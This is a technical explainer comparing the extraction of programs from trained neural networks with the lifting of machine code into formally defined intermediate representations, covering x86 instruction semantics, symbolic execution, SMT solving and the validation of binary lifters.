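# Extracting explicit programs from trained neural networks, compared with lifting machine code

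## What do lifting machine code and extracting a program from a network mean?

Program extraction turns a trained neural network into executable code, or an automaton, that behaves as the network does. Researchers have tried it on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, and on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The results range from finite state machines to Python code and programs in RASP, a programming language whose basic operations mirror those of a transformer. Lifting machine code is a related and much more settled practice in computer security. Analysts often have a program's machine code but not its source, so they use a binary lifter to translate the machine code into a small language with an exact mathematical meaning. A solver can then prove statements about the translated program. Whether networks allow anything similar depends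 partly on what counts as a network's instructions, and people who make the comparison disagree about that.

### Machine code and lifting

Machine code is a string of bytes that a processor splits into instructions and executes. A processor's instruction set is the documented list of instructions it can execute, with their encodings and effects. For the processors in most PCs, Intel publishes the list as the second volume of its Software Developer's Manual.

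The instruction `add eax, ebx` adds the numbers in `eax` and `ebx`, two 32-bit storage slots inside the processor called registers, and leaves the sum in `eax`. In memory, the instruction is two bytes, either 01 D8 or 03 C3 in hexadecimal, because the instruction set has two forms of addition that can both encode it.

Disassembly turns those bytes back into the text `add eax, ebx`. For a single instruction this is mostly a table lookup, and *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of notes on a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona, describes it as the easy part of the job. But the text only names the instruction and leaves out some of its effects. The addition also changes six flags, one-bit registers that record facts about the result, and whether a later instruction jumps may depend on one of them.

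Lifting writes all of this out. The lifter's output is an intermediate representation (IR), a small language, independent of the processor, in which every effect of an instruction appears explicitly. One such language is DBA, which belongs to the analysis platform BINSEC. According to *Get rid of inline assembly through verification-oriented lifting* (2019), DBA has only two kinds of value (bit strings and memory) and three kinds of instruction (assignments, jumps and conditionals), which is enough to encode the major instruction sets. In a notation close to it, the addition becomes:

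```
t   := eax + ebx                          sum of two 32-bit strings, modulo 2^32
CF  := t <u eax                           carry: the unsigned sum did not fit
ZF  := (t = 0)                            the result is zero
SF  := t <s 0                             the result is negative, read as signed
OF  := bit 31 of (eax ⊕ t) ∧ (ebx ⊕ t)    the signed sum did not fit
eax := t
```

Two more lines would cover the remaining flags. On a 64-bit processor, a third line would clear the upper half of the larger register that contains `eax`.

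These lines are useful because the IR has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition that gives every well-formed expression exactly one meaning. The English word "adds" doesn't specify what happens when the sum is too large for 32 bits, but `+` in the IR means addition modulo 2^32. If `eax` holds the largest 32-bit number and `ebx` holds 1, then `t` is 0 and the carry and zero flags are both 1.

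An exact definition also allows reasoning about inputs that nobody has tried. For example, this instruction can leave the zero flag at 1 and the carry flag at 0 only if both registers held 0. A zero flag of 1 means that the true sum is a multiple of 2^32, and a carry flag of 0 means that it is smaller than 2^32, so the sum must be 0. This argument covers all 2^64 pairs of inputs without running the instruction. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical constraints over numbers and bit strings can all hold at once, does this kind of reasoning automatically. The constraints come from symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete values.

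Lifting does not recover what the program is for. If `eax` holds an account balance, you can't tell that from the lifted code. Working that out is the larger job of reverse engineering. According to Yona, practitioners rarely try to translate a whole program back into source code. Instead, they find the part that matters to them, guess what it does and test the guess.

### Networks as graphs of operators

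A neural network is a fixed graph of operators with trained weights. An operator is an operation on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Examples include matrix multiplication and ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Another operator, softmax, turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the scores 2 and 0 become roughly 0.88 and 0.12. Engineers choose the graph, and training sets the weights through many small adjustments that reduce the network's error on examples. The intermediate values computed when the network runs on an input are called its activations.

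A recurrent network keeps a vector called the hidden state, `h`, and applies the same update function to it at every symbol `x` of the sequence. An output function turns the state into an answer:

```
h_t = σ(W h_(t-1) + U x_t + b)
y_t = V h_t + c
```

Here `W`, `U`, `V`, `b` and `c` are weights and `σ` is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. The network resembles a finite state machine, except that its state is a vector of real numbers rather than an item from a finite list.

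A network small enough to set up by hand shows what extraction would involve. Let it read bits, and let its hidden state have two entries, `a` and `b`, both 0 at the start:

```
a_t = ReLU(a_(t-1) + b_(t-1) - x_t)
b_t = ReLU(x_t - a_(t-1) - b_(t-1))
```

On the input 1, 0, 1, the state goes through (0,1), (1,0) and (0,0). The sum `a + b` is 1 when the number of ones so far is odd and 0 when it is even, so the network tracks parity. An extracted program would be a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", that switches at every 1. Connecting this program to the network requires an abstraction map, a function from the network's activation vectors to the program's symbols or variables. Here it sends (0,0) to "even", and both (0,1) and (1,0) to "odd".

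The lifted addition includes a translation of every instruction, but the extracted parity machine has no counterpart for the network's individual multiplications and ReLUs. Someone had to come up with the terms "even" and "odd", which appear nowhere in the weights. In a network that learned parity from examples, the numbers would also be untidy, and the map would have to allow for that.

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes all positions together. An embedding matrix `W_E` turns each token into a vector. Each position then has a running vector, `x_i`, to which every layer adds its results. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer contains several attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

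An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position, compares the query of position `i` with the keys of `i` and all earlier positions, and takes a weighted average of their values:

```
q_i = W_Q x_i      k_j = W_K x_j      v_j = W_V x_j
A_ij = softmax over j ≤ i of (q_i · k_j / √d)
head(x)_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j
```

`d` is the length of the query and key vectors. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the weights `A` determine which positions the information comes from, and the product `W_O W_V` separately determines what gets copied and in what form.

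The MLP works on one position at a time:

```
MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)
```

Each entry of `W_in x` belongs to one neuron. The neuron takes a dot product with `x`, applies `σ`, and adds its own output vector to the residual stream, scaled by the result. Layer normalisation usually comes before each set of heads and each MLP. It rescales the vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned gain `g` and shift `s` to every entry:

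```
LN(x) = g ⊙ (x - mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε) + s
```

`⊙` multiplies entry by entry, and `ε` is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix `W_U` maps each vector to one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each of these formulas is short, and the difficulty is how many there are. GPT-3, whose dimensions Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers* uses for illustration, has 96 layers, a residual stream 12,288 numbers wide, about 9,200 attention heads and some 4.7 million neurons.

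### Where the comparison with binaries comes from

The comparison between neural networks and compiled programs dates from 2019 or earlier. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the Alignment Forum user evhub (2019) reported that Olah, then the head of an interpretability team at OpenAI, pictured something like reverse compilation, which would turn a network into code a human can understand, possibly code as long as the Linux kernel. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compared an image-recognition network to a large compiled binary. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied the comparison to transformers in the paper now usually cited for it. They described mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the detailed computations inside a network, as similar to turning complicated binaries into human-readable source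 code.

They hoped for a more systematic way to explain the safety problems of existing models, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate the problems of future models. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) gave a reason to think the approach could work. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody can understand the network by going through its behaviour case by case. The same is true of an ordinary program, but programmers can still understand it because its code is a finite description of its behaviour. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behaviour.

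Elhage and colleagues took apart much less than they hoped to. Their models had at most two layers and no MLPs, and they left out layer normalisation. They acknowledged that MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and that they had made little progress on them. They were also aiming for source code, which goes well beyond what a lifter produces. We could conceivably lift a network and still be unable to recover anything readable from it.

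Versions of the comparison also differ on what corresponds to an instruction. For Voss and colleagues, the weights are the compiled assembly instructions, and neurons are roughly the registers or variables. In Olah's table, the weights are the program binary, the architecture is the processor, and the activations are the memory. The Made of Bugs post, by an engineer on Anthropic's interpretability team, suggests that the layers are the instructions and the weights are their operands, like `eax` and `ebx` in the addition above. These are loose analogies, not meant as definitions, but the claim that "networks have no well-defined primitives" can be true under one and false under another.

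### What "network primitive" can mean

**Operators** are the tensor operations from which engineers build the graph, such as matrix multiplication, ReLU, softmax and layer normalisation. In the parity network they are multiplication by the weights, addition and ReLU. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "program" in this sense when it writes a network as an expression in a functional language whose basic operations are layers. There are few operators, and the model's code lists them all.

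**Learned components** are parts whose behaviour comes from training, such as a particular attention head, neuron, or direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of activations). All neurons in an MLP apply the same operators, but their weights differ, so they contribute different things. The parity network has two neurons, `a` and `b`. `a` is nonzero when the count so far was odd and the new bit is 0, while `b` is nonzero when the count was even and the new bit is 1. This network happens to compute parity using these two conditions, which nobody would have asked for.

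**Features** are properties of the input that a network represents internally, often as directions in activation space. In the parity network, the feature is "the count is odd", and its direction is `a + b`, which is not the direction of either neuron. The term is much less settled than the other two. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, calls it "a central yet elusive concept". Olah considered several definitions and was not fully happy with any. Defining a feature as a property that people can articulate excludes anything a network might represent that humans have no concept for. Defining features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes avoids this problem but is vague. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong.

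Individual neurons often do not correspond to single features. Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, with slight overlap between directions. The features interfere little with each other as long as few are active at once. Under this hypothesis, each neuron takes part in many features, so its activation does not correspond to any single property that a person would name. Researchers have demonstrated superposition in toy models, and there is good evidence that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that unrelated inputs activate the same neuron.

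Olah sees this as similar to ordinary reverse engineering, since an analyst with a binary also has to divide memory into variables and work out what each one holds. Yona's notes emphasise the difference more, pointing out that software mostly represents its inputs in standard, easily recognised ways, while a network's representations take a lot of effort to find.

A network could fail to be liftable in several ways. Its operators might lack a formal semantics, in which case lifting would fail for the same reason it fails on an undocumented processor. The operators might be well defined while the components and features needed to write a readable program remain unidentified. Or "feature" might be too loose a notion for there to be anything definite to identify. The first problem calls for mathematics about tensor operations, and the second for experiments on particular trained models. The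 rest of this report is about which of the three kinds of primitive lacks a formal semantics, which is merely unidentified, and which of these two problems matters more.

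## How does a lifter make machine code open to formal reasoning?

A lifter works through a program one instruction at a time, replaces each instruction with a few lines of IR, and then connects and simplifies the result. Three instructions are enough to show the process:

```
83 C0 03    add eax, 3
83 F8 0A    cmp eax, 10
72 10       jb  L
```

This program adds 3 to `eax`, compares the sum with 10, and jumps to the address `L` if the sum is below 10. On x86 processors, "below" means that both numbers are treated as unsigned, from 0 to 2^32 - 1. The instruction `jl` ("jump if less") treats the same bits as signed numbers.

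### From bytes to IR

The lifter first decodes the bytes into instructions. The byte 83 stands for arithmetic with a one-byte constant. Three bits in the middle of the next byte select the operation (000 for `add`, 111 for `cmp`), and the other bits select `eax`. In the last instruction, 72 means `jb`, and the hexadecimal 10 puts `L` 16 bytes past the end of the jump.

All of this depends on the decoder starting at the right byte, because x86 instructions vary in length and nothing in the file separates them. If the decoder started one byte late, at C0, it would report no error, because the remaining seven bytes also form three valid instructions: a rotation of a byte in memory, an instruction that clears the carry flag, and an `or` of a register with another byte in memory.

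Next, the lifter looks up a template for each instruction and fills in the operands. In the formal model of Recoules, Lemerre and colleagues (2021), in *Interface Compliance of Inline Assembly*, a piece of assembly is a function from one machine state to the next, and a machine state is a map from registers and memory cells to values. A template spells out this function for one kind of instruction. BINSEC writes its templates in DBA, whose whole grammar, as *Get rid of inline assembly through verification-oriented lifting* presents it, fits in a few lines:

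```
inst  ::=  lv := e  |  goto e  |  if e then goto e else goto e
lv    ::=  var  |  @[e]n
e     ::=  cst  |  lv  |  unop e  |  binop e e  |  e ? e : e
unop  ::=  ¬ | - | uext_n | sext_n | extract_i..j
binop ::=  + | - | × | udiv | urem | sdiv | srem
        |  ∧ | ∨ | ⊕ | shl | shr | sar
        |  = | ≠ | >u | <u | >s | <s | concat
```

An `lv` is anything a program can assign to, either a variable (such as a register or a flag) or `n` bytes of memory at address `e`. `uext` lengthens a bit string with zeros, `sext` lengthens it with copies of its top bit, and `extract` selects bits from it. The letters `u` and `s` mark unsigned and signed operations.

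DBA has no floating-point numbers. The same paper leaves them out of scope because they are hard for the lifter, the solver and the verifier to handle well. Much machine code never uses floating point, but most neural networks do.

With the operands filled in, the example becomes:

```
add eax, 3:   t   := eax + 3
              CF  := t <u eax
              ZF  := t = 0
              SF  := t <s 0
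              OF  := extract_31..31((eax ⊕ t) ∧ (3 ⊕ t))
              AF  := extract_4..4(eax ⊕ 3 ⊕ t)
              PF  := ¬(t0 ⊕ t1 ⊕ ... ⊕ t7)
              eax := t

cmp eax, 10:  t   := eax - 10
              CF  := eax <u 10
              ZF  := t = 0
              SF  := t <s 0
              OF  := extract_31..31((eax ⊕ 10) ∧ (eax ⊕ t))
              AF  := extract_4..4(eax ⊕ 10 ⊕ t)
              PF  := ¬(t0 ⊕ t1 ⊕ ... ⊕ t7)

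jb L:         if CF then goto L else goto next
```

`t0` to `t7` are the lowest eight bits of `t`. The IR shows that `cmp` subtracts, discards the result and keeps the flags, and that `jb` depends only on the carry flag. It also shows effects on memory. For example, `push eax` becomes `esp := esp - 4` followed by `@[esp]4 := eax`.

The lifter then joins these pieces into a control-flow graph. It groups instructions that always run one after another into a basic block and draws an edge from each block to every block that could run next. The three instructions form the end of one block, which has an edge to the block at `L` and another to the block that starts right after the jump.

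Some edges in the control-flow graph are hard to find because the program computes the target of a jump while it runs. A `switch` statement often compiles to a jump through a table of addresses, and every function return jumps to whatever address is on the stack. No algorithm can find all the targets of such jumps in every program, or always tell code from data, so many lifters guess from patterns typical of particular compilers.

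*BinRec* (Altinay, Nash and colleagues, 2020) avoids guessing by running the program and lifting the instructions the processor executes. The lifted program is complete only for the paths that ran, and if it reaches any other path it has to stop or go back for more lifting. *No Bit Left Behind* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead lifts the code from every byte offset, including misreadings like the rotation above, and sends computed jumps through a lookup table that covers all of these offsets. All 12 programs in a standard benchmark suite, SPECint 2006, produced correct output after lifting. But the lifted programs had on average 49.6 times as many basic blocks as the originals and took 3.74 times as long to run, and Huang and colleagues call the method an unlikely candidate for practical use in its current form.

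Exact semantics for every instruction don't guarantee an exact translation of every program, because the lifter still has to work out which bytes are instructions. This is an identification problem like the search for features in a neural network, but much narrower.

The last step is simplification. Nothing reads the flags that `add` sets before `cmp` overwrites them, so the lifter can delete them. If the code after the jump doesn't read the remaining flags either, the program shrinks to two lines:

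```
eax := eax + 3
if eax <u 10 then goto L else goto next
```

Trail of Bits' *McSema* (2017), a post by a security company about its own lifter, credits this kind of clean-up with making the output easier to analyse. The clean-up requires care, however. In an example from *Get rid of inline assembly*, the program subtracts 1 from `ecx` and then executes `jg`, "jump if greater", which jumps when `ZF = 0` and `SF = OF`. This condition can be rewritten as `ecx + 1 > 1`, where `ecx` is the value after the subtraction. The simpler `ecx > 0` is wrong when `ecx` started as the most negative number, because subtracting 1 wraps around to the largest positive number, yet the processor doesn't jump. The paper's tool only makes such a replacement after an SMT solver has proved that the old and new conditions are equivalent.

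### How the intermediate representations differ

*Testing Intermediate Representations for Binary Analysis* (Kim, Faerevaag and colleagues, 2017) compares IRs by two properties. An IR is explicit if every statement changes only one variable, and self-contained if the IR alone determines the whole effect of an instruction. DBA has both properties, as does BIL, the language of the analysis platform BAP. In BIL, the instruction `inc ecx`, which adds 1 to a register, becomes seven assignments: one saves the old value, one updates the register, and five set flags.

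VEX has neither property. It comes from Valgrind, a tool that instruments programs while they run, and the analysis framework angr adopted it. According to angr's *Intermediate Representation*, an operation that would change the flags only stores a code for itself in a variable called `cc_op` and its arguments in `cc_dep1` and `cc_dep2`. The flags are computed only when needed, often by a helper function written in C. This saves time when a program runs, but a solver can't reason about a C function that isn't in the IR. According to *B2R2* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2019), angr needs about 1,700 lines of extra code to handle these helpers.

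P-code is the IR of Ghidra, a reverse engineering suite from the US National Security Agency. Like BIL, it usually has separate operations for the flags. Every operand is a location given by an address space, an offset and a size, so a register is a location in a small separate memory.

LLVM IR is the intermediate representation of the LLVM compiler framework. It predates most lifters, and compilers normally produce it from source code. It has typed values and functions, and a program assigns each value only once. Trail of Bits' *Remill* lifts machine instructions to LLVM IR, so the lifted program can use LLVM's existing optimisations and its code generators for many processors.

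These languages also differ in how precisely their meaning is defined. Jung and colleagues say that only a few IRs, including DBA, have a formal semantics. Others are defined partly by their documentation and partly by how their tools behave. That is usually enough to build an analyser, but a proof about the lifted program then depends on how the analyser interprets the IR.

### Running the program on an unknown

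Symbolic execution starts the simplified program with `eax = a`, where `a` stands for any 32-bit number. After the first line, `eax` is the expression `a + 3`. At the branch, the engine can't say which way the program goes, so it follows both ways and records a condition for each:

```
jump to L:    (a + 3) mod 2^32 < 10
continue:     (a + 3) mod 2^32 ≥ 10
```

Conditions collected in this way are called path constraints. To find an input that reaches `L`, the engine passes the constraint to an SMT solver in a standard notation:

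```
(declare-const a (_ BitVec 32))
(assert (bvult (bvadd a #x00000003) #x0000000a))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

`bvadd` adds bit strings and `bvult` means "unsigned less than". The solver reports that the constraint can hold and gives an example, perhaps `a = 0`. With the added constraint that `a` is greater than 6, it gives another, such as 4,294,967,295, the largest 32-bit number. Adding 3 to that gives 2^32 + 2, which wraps around to 2. If the engine keeps excluding the solutions already found, the solver eventually reports that none are left, which proves that the only solutions are 0 to 6 and the three largest 32-bit numbers, 4,294,967,293 to 4,294,967,295.

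Solvers typically do this by turning the constraint into a formula about individual bits. If `a_i` and `b_i` are the bits of the two numbers and `c_i` is the carry into position `i`, then:

```
sum_i  =  a_i ⊕ b_i ⊕ c_i
c_0 = 0,   c_(i+1)  =  (a_i ∧ b_i) ∨ (a_i ∧ c_i) ∨ (b_i ∧ c_i)
```

The sum has 32 bits, so any carry out of the top position is dropped and the result wraps around. The solver then searches for true and false values that satisfy all the formulas together, and ruling out one partial assignment can eliminate billions of inputs.

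An inaccurate semantics gives a different answer. If the translation treats `+` as addition of ordinary whole numbers, the constraint becomes `a + 3 < 10`, and the solver correctly reports the seven solutions 0 to 6. An analyst would conclude that no value above 6 reaches `L`, and the proof would be valid, but for a different program. If the lifter confuses `jb` with `jl`, more than two billion inputs reach `L`, because every sum that is negative as a signed number counts as less than 10. If the template for `cmp` forgets the carry flag, the jump uses the stale flag from `add`, so only the three largest values reach `L`. All three mistakes produce well-formed IR, so the solver cannot detect them.

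### Paths and loops

Larger programs have many branches, and each branch that depends on the input can double the number of paths. Twenty independent branches in a row give about a million paths. This growth is called path explosion. Neural networks have a similar problem because every ReLU has two cases.

Loops further increase the number of paths the engine has to explore. *Get rid of inline assembly* discusses `rep stosl`, a single instruction that copies the value in `eax` into `ecx` consecutive 32-bit memory cells. It lifts to a loop with a test at the top. If `ecx` is unknown, the engine has to split at every pass, which gives one path for each of the 2^32 possible values of `ecx`.

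One response is to explore only some paths. In concolic execution, the engine follows the path taken by one concrete input and uses a solver to find inputs that would leave that path at each branch. This finds bugs but can't prove their absence unless it eventually covers every path.

Another response is to prove a property of the whole loop. Suppose that `eax` is 0, as in the paper's example. The statement "every cell up to the current position holds 0" is true before the first pass, and each pass keeps it true, so it holds at the end for any `ecx`. *Get rid of inline assembly* reports such a proof with Frama-C, a verifier for C programs, but only after its tool had turned the lifted code into C with proper variables and a clear loop. Frama-C couldn't prove that a plain translation of the same instruction met its specification, although the two versions had the same meaning.

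### How much the IR affects the solver

*Systematic Comparison of Symbolic Execution Systems* (Poeplau and Francillon, 2019) compares four engines to examine how much the choice of IR matters. KLEE uses LLVM IR that a compiler generates from C source code, S2E lifts binaries to LLVM IR, angr lifts them to VEX, and Qsym executes machine code directly without an IR.

They first counted IR instructions per machine instruction on 123 programs from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a US government hacking competition, and 106 standard Unix tools. The ratio was about 0.75 for KLEE, which starts from source code. For the tools that start from binaries, it was 4.6 to 5.4 for angr and 6.3 to 6.7 for S2E. KLEE and S2E use the same IR and share an execution engine, so most of the gap between them comes from starting with a binary.

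Qsym was the fastest at executing instructions, followed by KLEE, S2E and angr. Poeplau and Francillon attribute much of angr's slowness to its Python implementation. To measure how hard the queries were, they recorded every query the engines sent and timed one solver, Z3, on all of them. Queries from source code were easier than queries from binaries, and lifting binaries to VEX or to LLVM made no observable difference.

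In one example, KLEE's query for the C expression `data[3] == 55` compares the byte with 55. S2E's query widens the byte to 64 bits, combines it with an unrelated large constant, adds the number that represents -55, and checks that the lowest eight bits of the sum are 0. The queries are equivalent, but S2E's relies on wraparound and makes the solver work through operations that cancel out.

The timing experiments covered only the 24 of the competition's 131 programs that ran in all four engines, and Poeplau and Francillon couldn't rule out that some of KLEE's advantage came from details of its implementation. Still, their results suggest that the choice between reasonable IRs matters less than the information lost in compilation.

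### Accurate IR and readable IR

A lifter can try to recover some of that information, at the risk of getting it wrong. An and Lee (2025), in *Simplifying Lifter-generated Emulation Style LLVM IR for Analysis Suitability*, distinguish two styles of lifted code. Emulation-style IR imitates the processor, with a global variable for each register. The example program would look roughly like this in LLVM IR:

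```
%1 = load i32, ptr @EAX
%2 = add i32 %1, 3
store i32 %2, ptr @EAX
%3 = icmp ult i32 %2, 10
br i1 %3, label %L, label %next
```

High-level IR would look more like compiler output:

```
%1 = add i32 %x, 3
%2 = icmp ult i32 %1, 10
br i1 %2, label %L, label %next
```

Here `%x` is a local variable, and the code no longer refers to the register. The second version is correct only if nothing else in the program still needs the sum in `eax`, which the lifter has to establish. Emulation-style IR doesn't depend on this condition and, according to An and Lee, is functionally more accurate but less suitable for analysis. Huang and colleagues chose it because they could reuse the well-tested instruction semantics of the emulator QEMU. In their measurements, keeping registers in global variables was the largest single cause of their slowdown.

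Recent work is mostly about getting high-level IR without losing accuracy. Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *Diatom* that they lifted the Linux kernel within ten minutes. *ATLAS* (2026) uses several cooperating AI agents to produce IR like a compiler's, on the grounds that IR can compile and still be useless for analysis. In its tests, a standard pointer analysis gave better results on this IR than on the output of RetDec, a rule-based lifter. LLVM's own checker can confirm that such IR is well formed, but not that it does what the machine code does. A template-based lifter preserves the machine code's behavior if its templates are correct.

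Some information is lost before lifting begins. Compilers discard local variable names, most types and buffer sizes, and software companies usually strip the remaining symbols before release. A lifter or an analyst can guess at the missing information, but the bytes are often consistent with more than one guess.

The three instructions from the beginning, for example, could come from the source line `if (x >= -3 && x < 7)`, where `x` is a signed number. Compilers often merge two such comparisons into one addition and one unsigned comparison. Read as signed numbers, the three largest 32-bit values are -3, -2 and -1, so the wraparound is intended and the code is correct. But the instructions could also come from `if (len + 3 < 10)`, where `len` is the unsigned length of a message and the check is meant to ensure that the message and a 3-byte header fit in a buffer. Here the wraparound is a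 security hole, because a message with a stated length of 4,294,967,295 bytes passes the check. The lifted code and the solver's ten solutions are the same in both cases. Whether the three solutions that wrap around are a bug depends on what `eax` was supposed to hold.

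## Where does a lifter get the meaning of each instruction, and how is it checked?

Programmers wrote the templates for most lifters by reading the processor's manual and working out what each instruction does. When Kim and colleagues tested lifters in 2017, Intel's manual had about 4,700 pages and Arm's had 6,354, and much of the description of instructions in them is in ordinary English.

Details are easy to miss in a manual's prose. The two bytes 6A FF encode `push 0xff`. The processor widens the one-byte constant to 32 bits by copying its top bit, then puts the result, FFFFFFFF, on the stack. As a signed number, this is -1. Intel's manual mentions the widening in the instruction's description, outside the pseudocode. Kim and colleagues found that the lifters of BAP and BINSEC both pushed 255 instead.

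In the doctoral dissertation *Scalable Validation of Binary Lifters*, Dasgupta (2020) counted 996 instruction names in the 64-bit x86 instruction set and 3,736 variants, which differ in the type and width of their operands. Variants with the same name can behave differently. For example, `movsd` copies 64 bits into the lower half of a 128-bit register. It also clears the upper half if the bits come from memory, but leaves it unchanged if they come from another register.

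For 32 of the 996 names, the manual leaves some results undefined. After `andn`, for example, a processor may set the parity flag to 0 or 1, or leave it unchanged. Dasgupta found that Remill writes 0, while the reverse engineering tool Radare2 keeps the old value. Each choice is correct for some processors, but an analysis that relies on it may be wrong for others.

### Formal specifications

A formal specification replaces the prose with definitions that a computer can execute and a solver can reason about. Dasgupta and several coauthors published one for 64-bit x86 in 2019. They wrote it in K, a framework that takes the rules of a language and generates an interpreter and a symbolic execution engine from them. In the notation used above, the rule for `andn`, with sources `b` and `m` and destination `d`, is:

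```
r   := ¬b ∧ m
d   := r
ZF  := (r = 0)
SF  := top bit of r
OF  := 0
CF  := 0
AF  := undef
PF  := undef
```

The symbol `undef` stands for any value the flag could have, chosen anew each time. The rule therefore has an exact meaning even though it permits several outcomes, and a proof that uses it holds for every processor that conforms to the manual.

The rule mentions only the operands, the destination and the flags. It doesn't depend on which program contains the instruction or what the programmer wanted, and earlier instructions matter only through the current values in registers and memory. The meaning of an instruction is local in the sense that the machine state before it determines the state after it, apart from the undefined results. A program's meaning is the composition of these steps. Anyone who has checked the translation of `andn` once can use the result in every program that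 contains it.

An instruction's meaning is harder to define on its own when several threads share memory. A load may return a value that another thread has just written, and processors let threads observe writes in different orders. Dasgupta's semantics leaves this out and treats instructions as sequential.

The specification covers 3,155 of the 3,736 variants. The rest are 336 deprecated variants, 210 that concern the operating system or concurrency, and 35 for encryption. Writing it took only eight person-months, partly because the team started from an earlier project, Strata, which had inferred the meaning of 1,905 variants from a processor's behaviour. Strata begins with a small set of instructions whose meaning is known. To learn a new one, it searches for a sequence of known instructions that gives the same outputs on a set of test inputs. When it has two such sequences, an SMT solver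 checks whether they are equivalent, and any input on which they differ becomes another test.

This method stopped working at about 60% of the instructions Dasgupta wanted to cover. Dasgupta added 58 instructions to the known set, and the search found 70 more variants within 20 minutes, then no more in two days. Choosing a better starting set would have required knowing roughly what the missing instructions did, and finding that out took about as much work as writing their rules by hand. So the team wrote the remaining rules from the manual.

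They then ran each instruction on more than 7,000 inputs and compared the results with Intel processors. They also ran 1,548 C test programs and compared the state after every instruction. All the programs matched, but together they used only about 30% of the supported instruction variants. The tests on single instructions revealed eight errors in Intel's manual, which Intel acknowledged and corrected. From the manual, for example, the shift instruction `vpsravd` appeared to depend on the lower 100 bits of one operand, but the processor used 128. The specification also has at least one known error. It rounds twice in instructions that multiply and add in one step, but the floating-point standard requires a single rounding.

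For other processors, the organisation responsible for the instruction set supplies the specification. Arm uses its own Architecture Specification Language and produces the formal text from the same materials as its manual. It tested the specification with an internal validation suite that runs billions of instructions, and used model checkers to compare the specification with five processors then in development. The specification includes memory protection and exceptions, which the x86 semantics lacks.

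Sail is a similar language from academic research. Its model of Arm's v8-A architecture is an automatic translation of Arm's own specification. Sail also has models of RISC-V, an open instruction set, and CHERI-MIPS, a research architecture, but it covers only a small part of x86. *Accurate and Extensible Symbolic Execution of Binary Code based on Formal ISA Semantics* (Tempel, Brandt and colleagues, 2024) reports that RISC-V chose the Sail model as its official formal specification in 2019.

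### Comparing lifters with each other

None of this existed for x86 when people first tried to test lifters systematically. The obvious approach, running an instruction on a processor and an emulator with the same random inputs and comparing the results, can miss errors. Kim and colleagues show this with the instruction `bsf`, which finds the lowest bit that is 1 in a 32-bit number. A lifter may translate it as a loop that tests one bit at a time. If the translation is wrong only when the loop reaches the top bit, the only input that triggers the error is 2^31, and a random test has a 1 in 2^32 chance of finding it. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance.

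The tool MeanDiff compares lifters with one another. It gives the same instruction to several lifters and translates their output into one common language. It runs each version symbolically to get a formula for every register and flag. An SMT solver then searches for an input on which the formulas differ. Such an input proves that at least one of the lifters is wrong, and a person then works out which.

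Kim and colleagues applied MeanDiff to BAP, BINSEC and PyVEX, the Python version of VEX. They generated 323,928 instructions for 32-bit x86 and about 1.16 million for 64-bit x86. The lifters disagreed on 65,940 instructions, and by hand the researchers traced these back to 24 distinct bugs, 14 of them in BINSEC, six in BAP and four in PyVEX. BINSEC's IR has a formal semantics, so a precise target language clearly doesn't make the translation into it correct. (The version they tested was BINSEC 0.1.)

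The method can't detect an error that all the lifters share, which can happen when their programmers read the same ambiguous sentence. MeanDiff also unrolls loops only once, so it would probably miss the hypothetical `bsf` error in a lifter that represents the instruction as a loop.

### Comparing a lifter with a specification

With a formal specification, one lifter is enough. The solver can then detect translation mistakes like the three in the previous section, which don't show in the lifted code alone. Suppose that a programmer writes the carry flag of `cmp eax, 10` as a signed comparison. The question for the solver is whether the two versions of the flag can ever differ:

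```
(declare-const eax (_ BitVec 32))
(assert (not (= (bvult eax #x0000000a)      ; specification
                (bvslt eax #x0000000a))))   ; lifted code
(check-sat)
```

The solver finds an input for which the template is wrong, such as 4,294,967,295. For a correct template, it would prove that no such input exists, so the template is right for all 2^32 values of `eax`. This technique is called translation validation because it checks the result of a translation and ignores how the translator works.

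In *Scalable Validation of Binary Lifters*, a 2020 conference paper with the same title as the dissertation, Dasgupta, Dinesh and colleagues applied it to McSema, Trail of Bits' lifter. They checked 1,349 instruction variants. The solver proved 1,314 translations correct, with a median time under half a second, and found counterexamples for 29, all of which McSema's developers confirmed as bugs. It timed out on the other six. The solver proved four of these correct once the researchers removed irrelevant constraints, and they inspected the last two, both multiplications, by hand.

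One of the bugs was in `xadd`, which adds two registers, puts the sum in one of them and moves that register's old value into the other. If both operands are the same register, the instruction should double it. McSema wrote the sum first and the old value second, so the register kept its original value. No test with two different registers would reveal this. Kim and colleagues had also found errors in `xadd` in all three lifters they tested.

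Dasgupta and colleagues had to leave out another 573 instruction variants that McSema supports. Proving equivalence requires formal semantics for both x86 and LLVM IR. They had the x86 semantics for these variants, but the LLVM IR semantics they used had no floating-point numbers or vectors and lacked some of LLVM's built-in functions.

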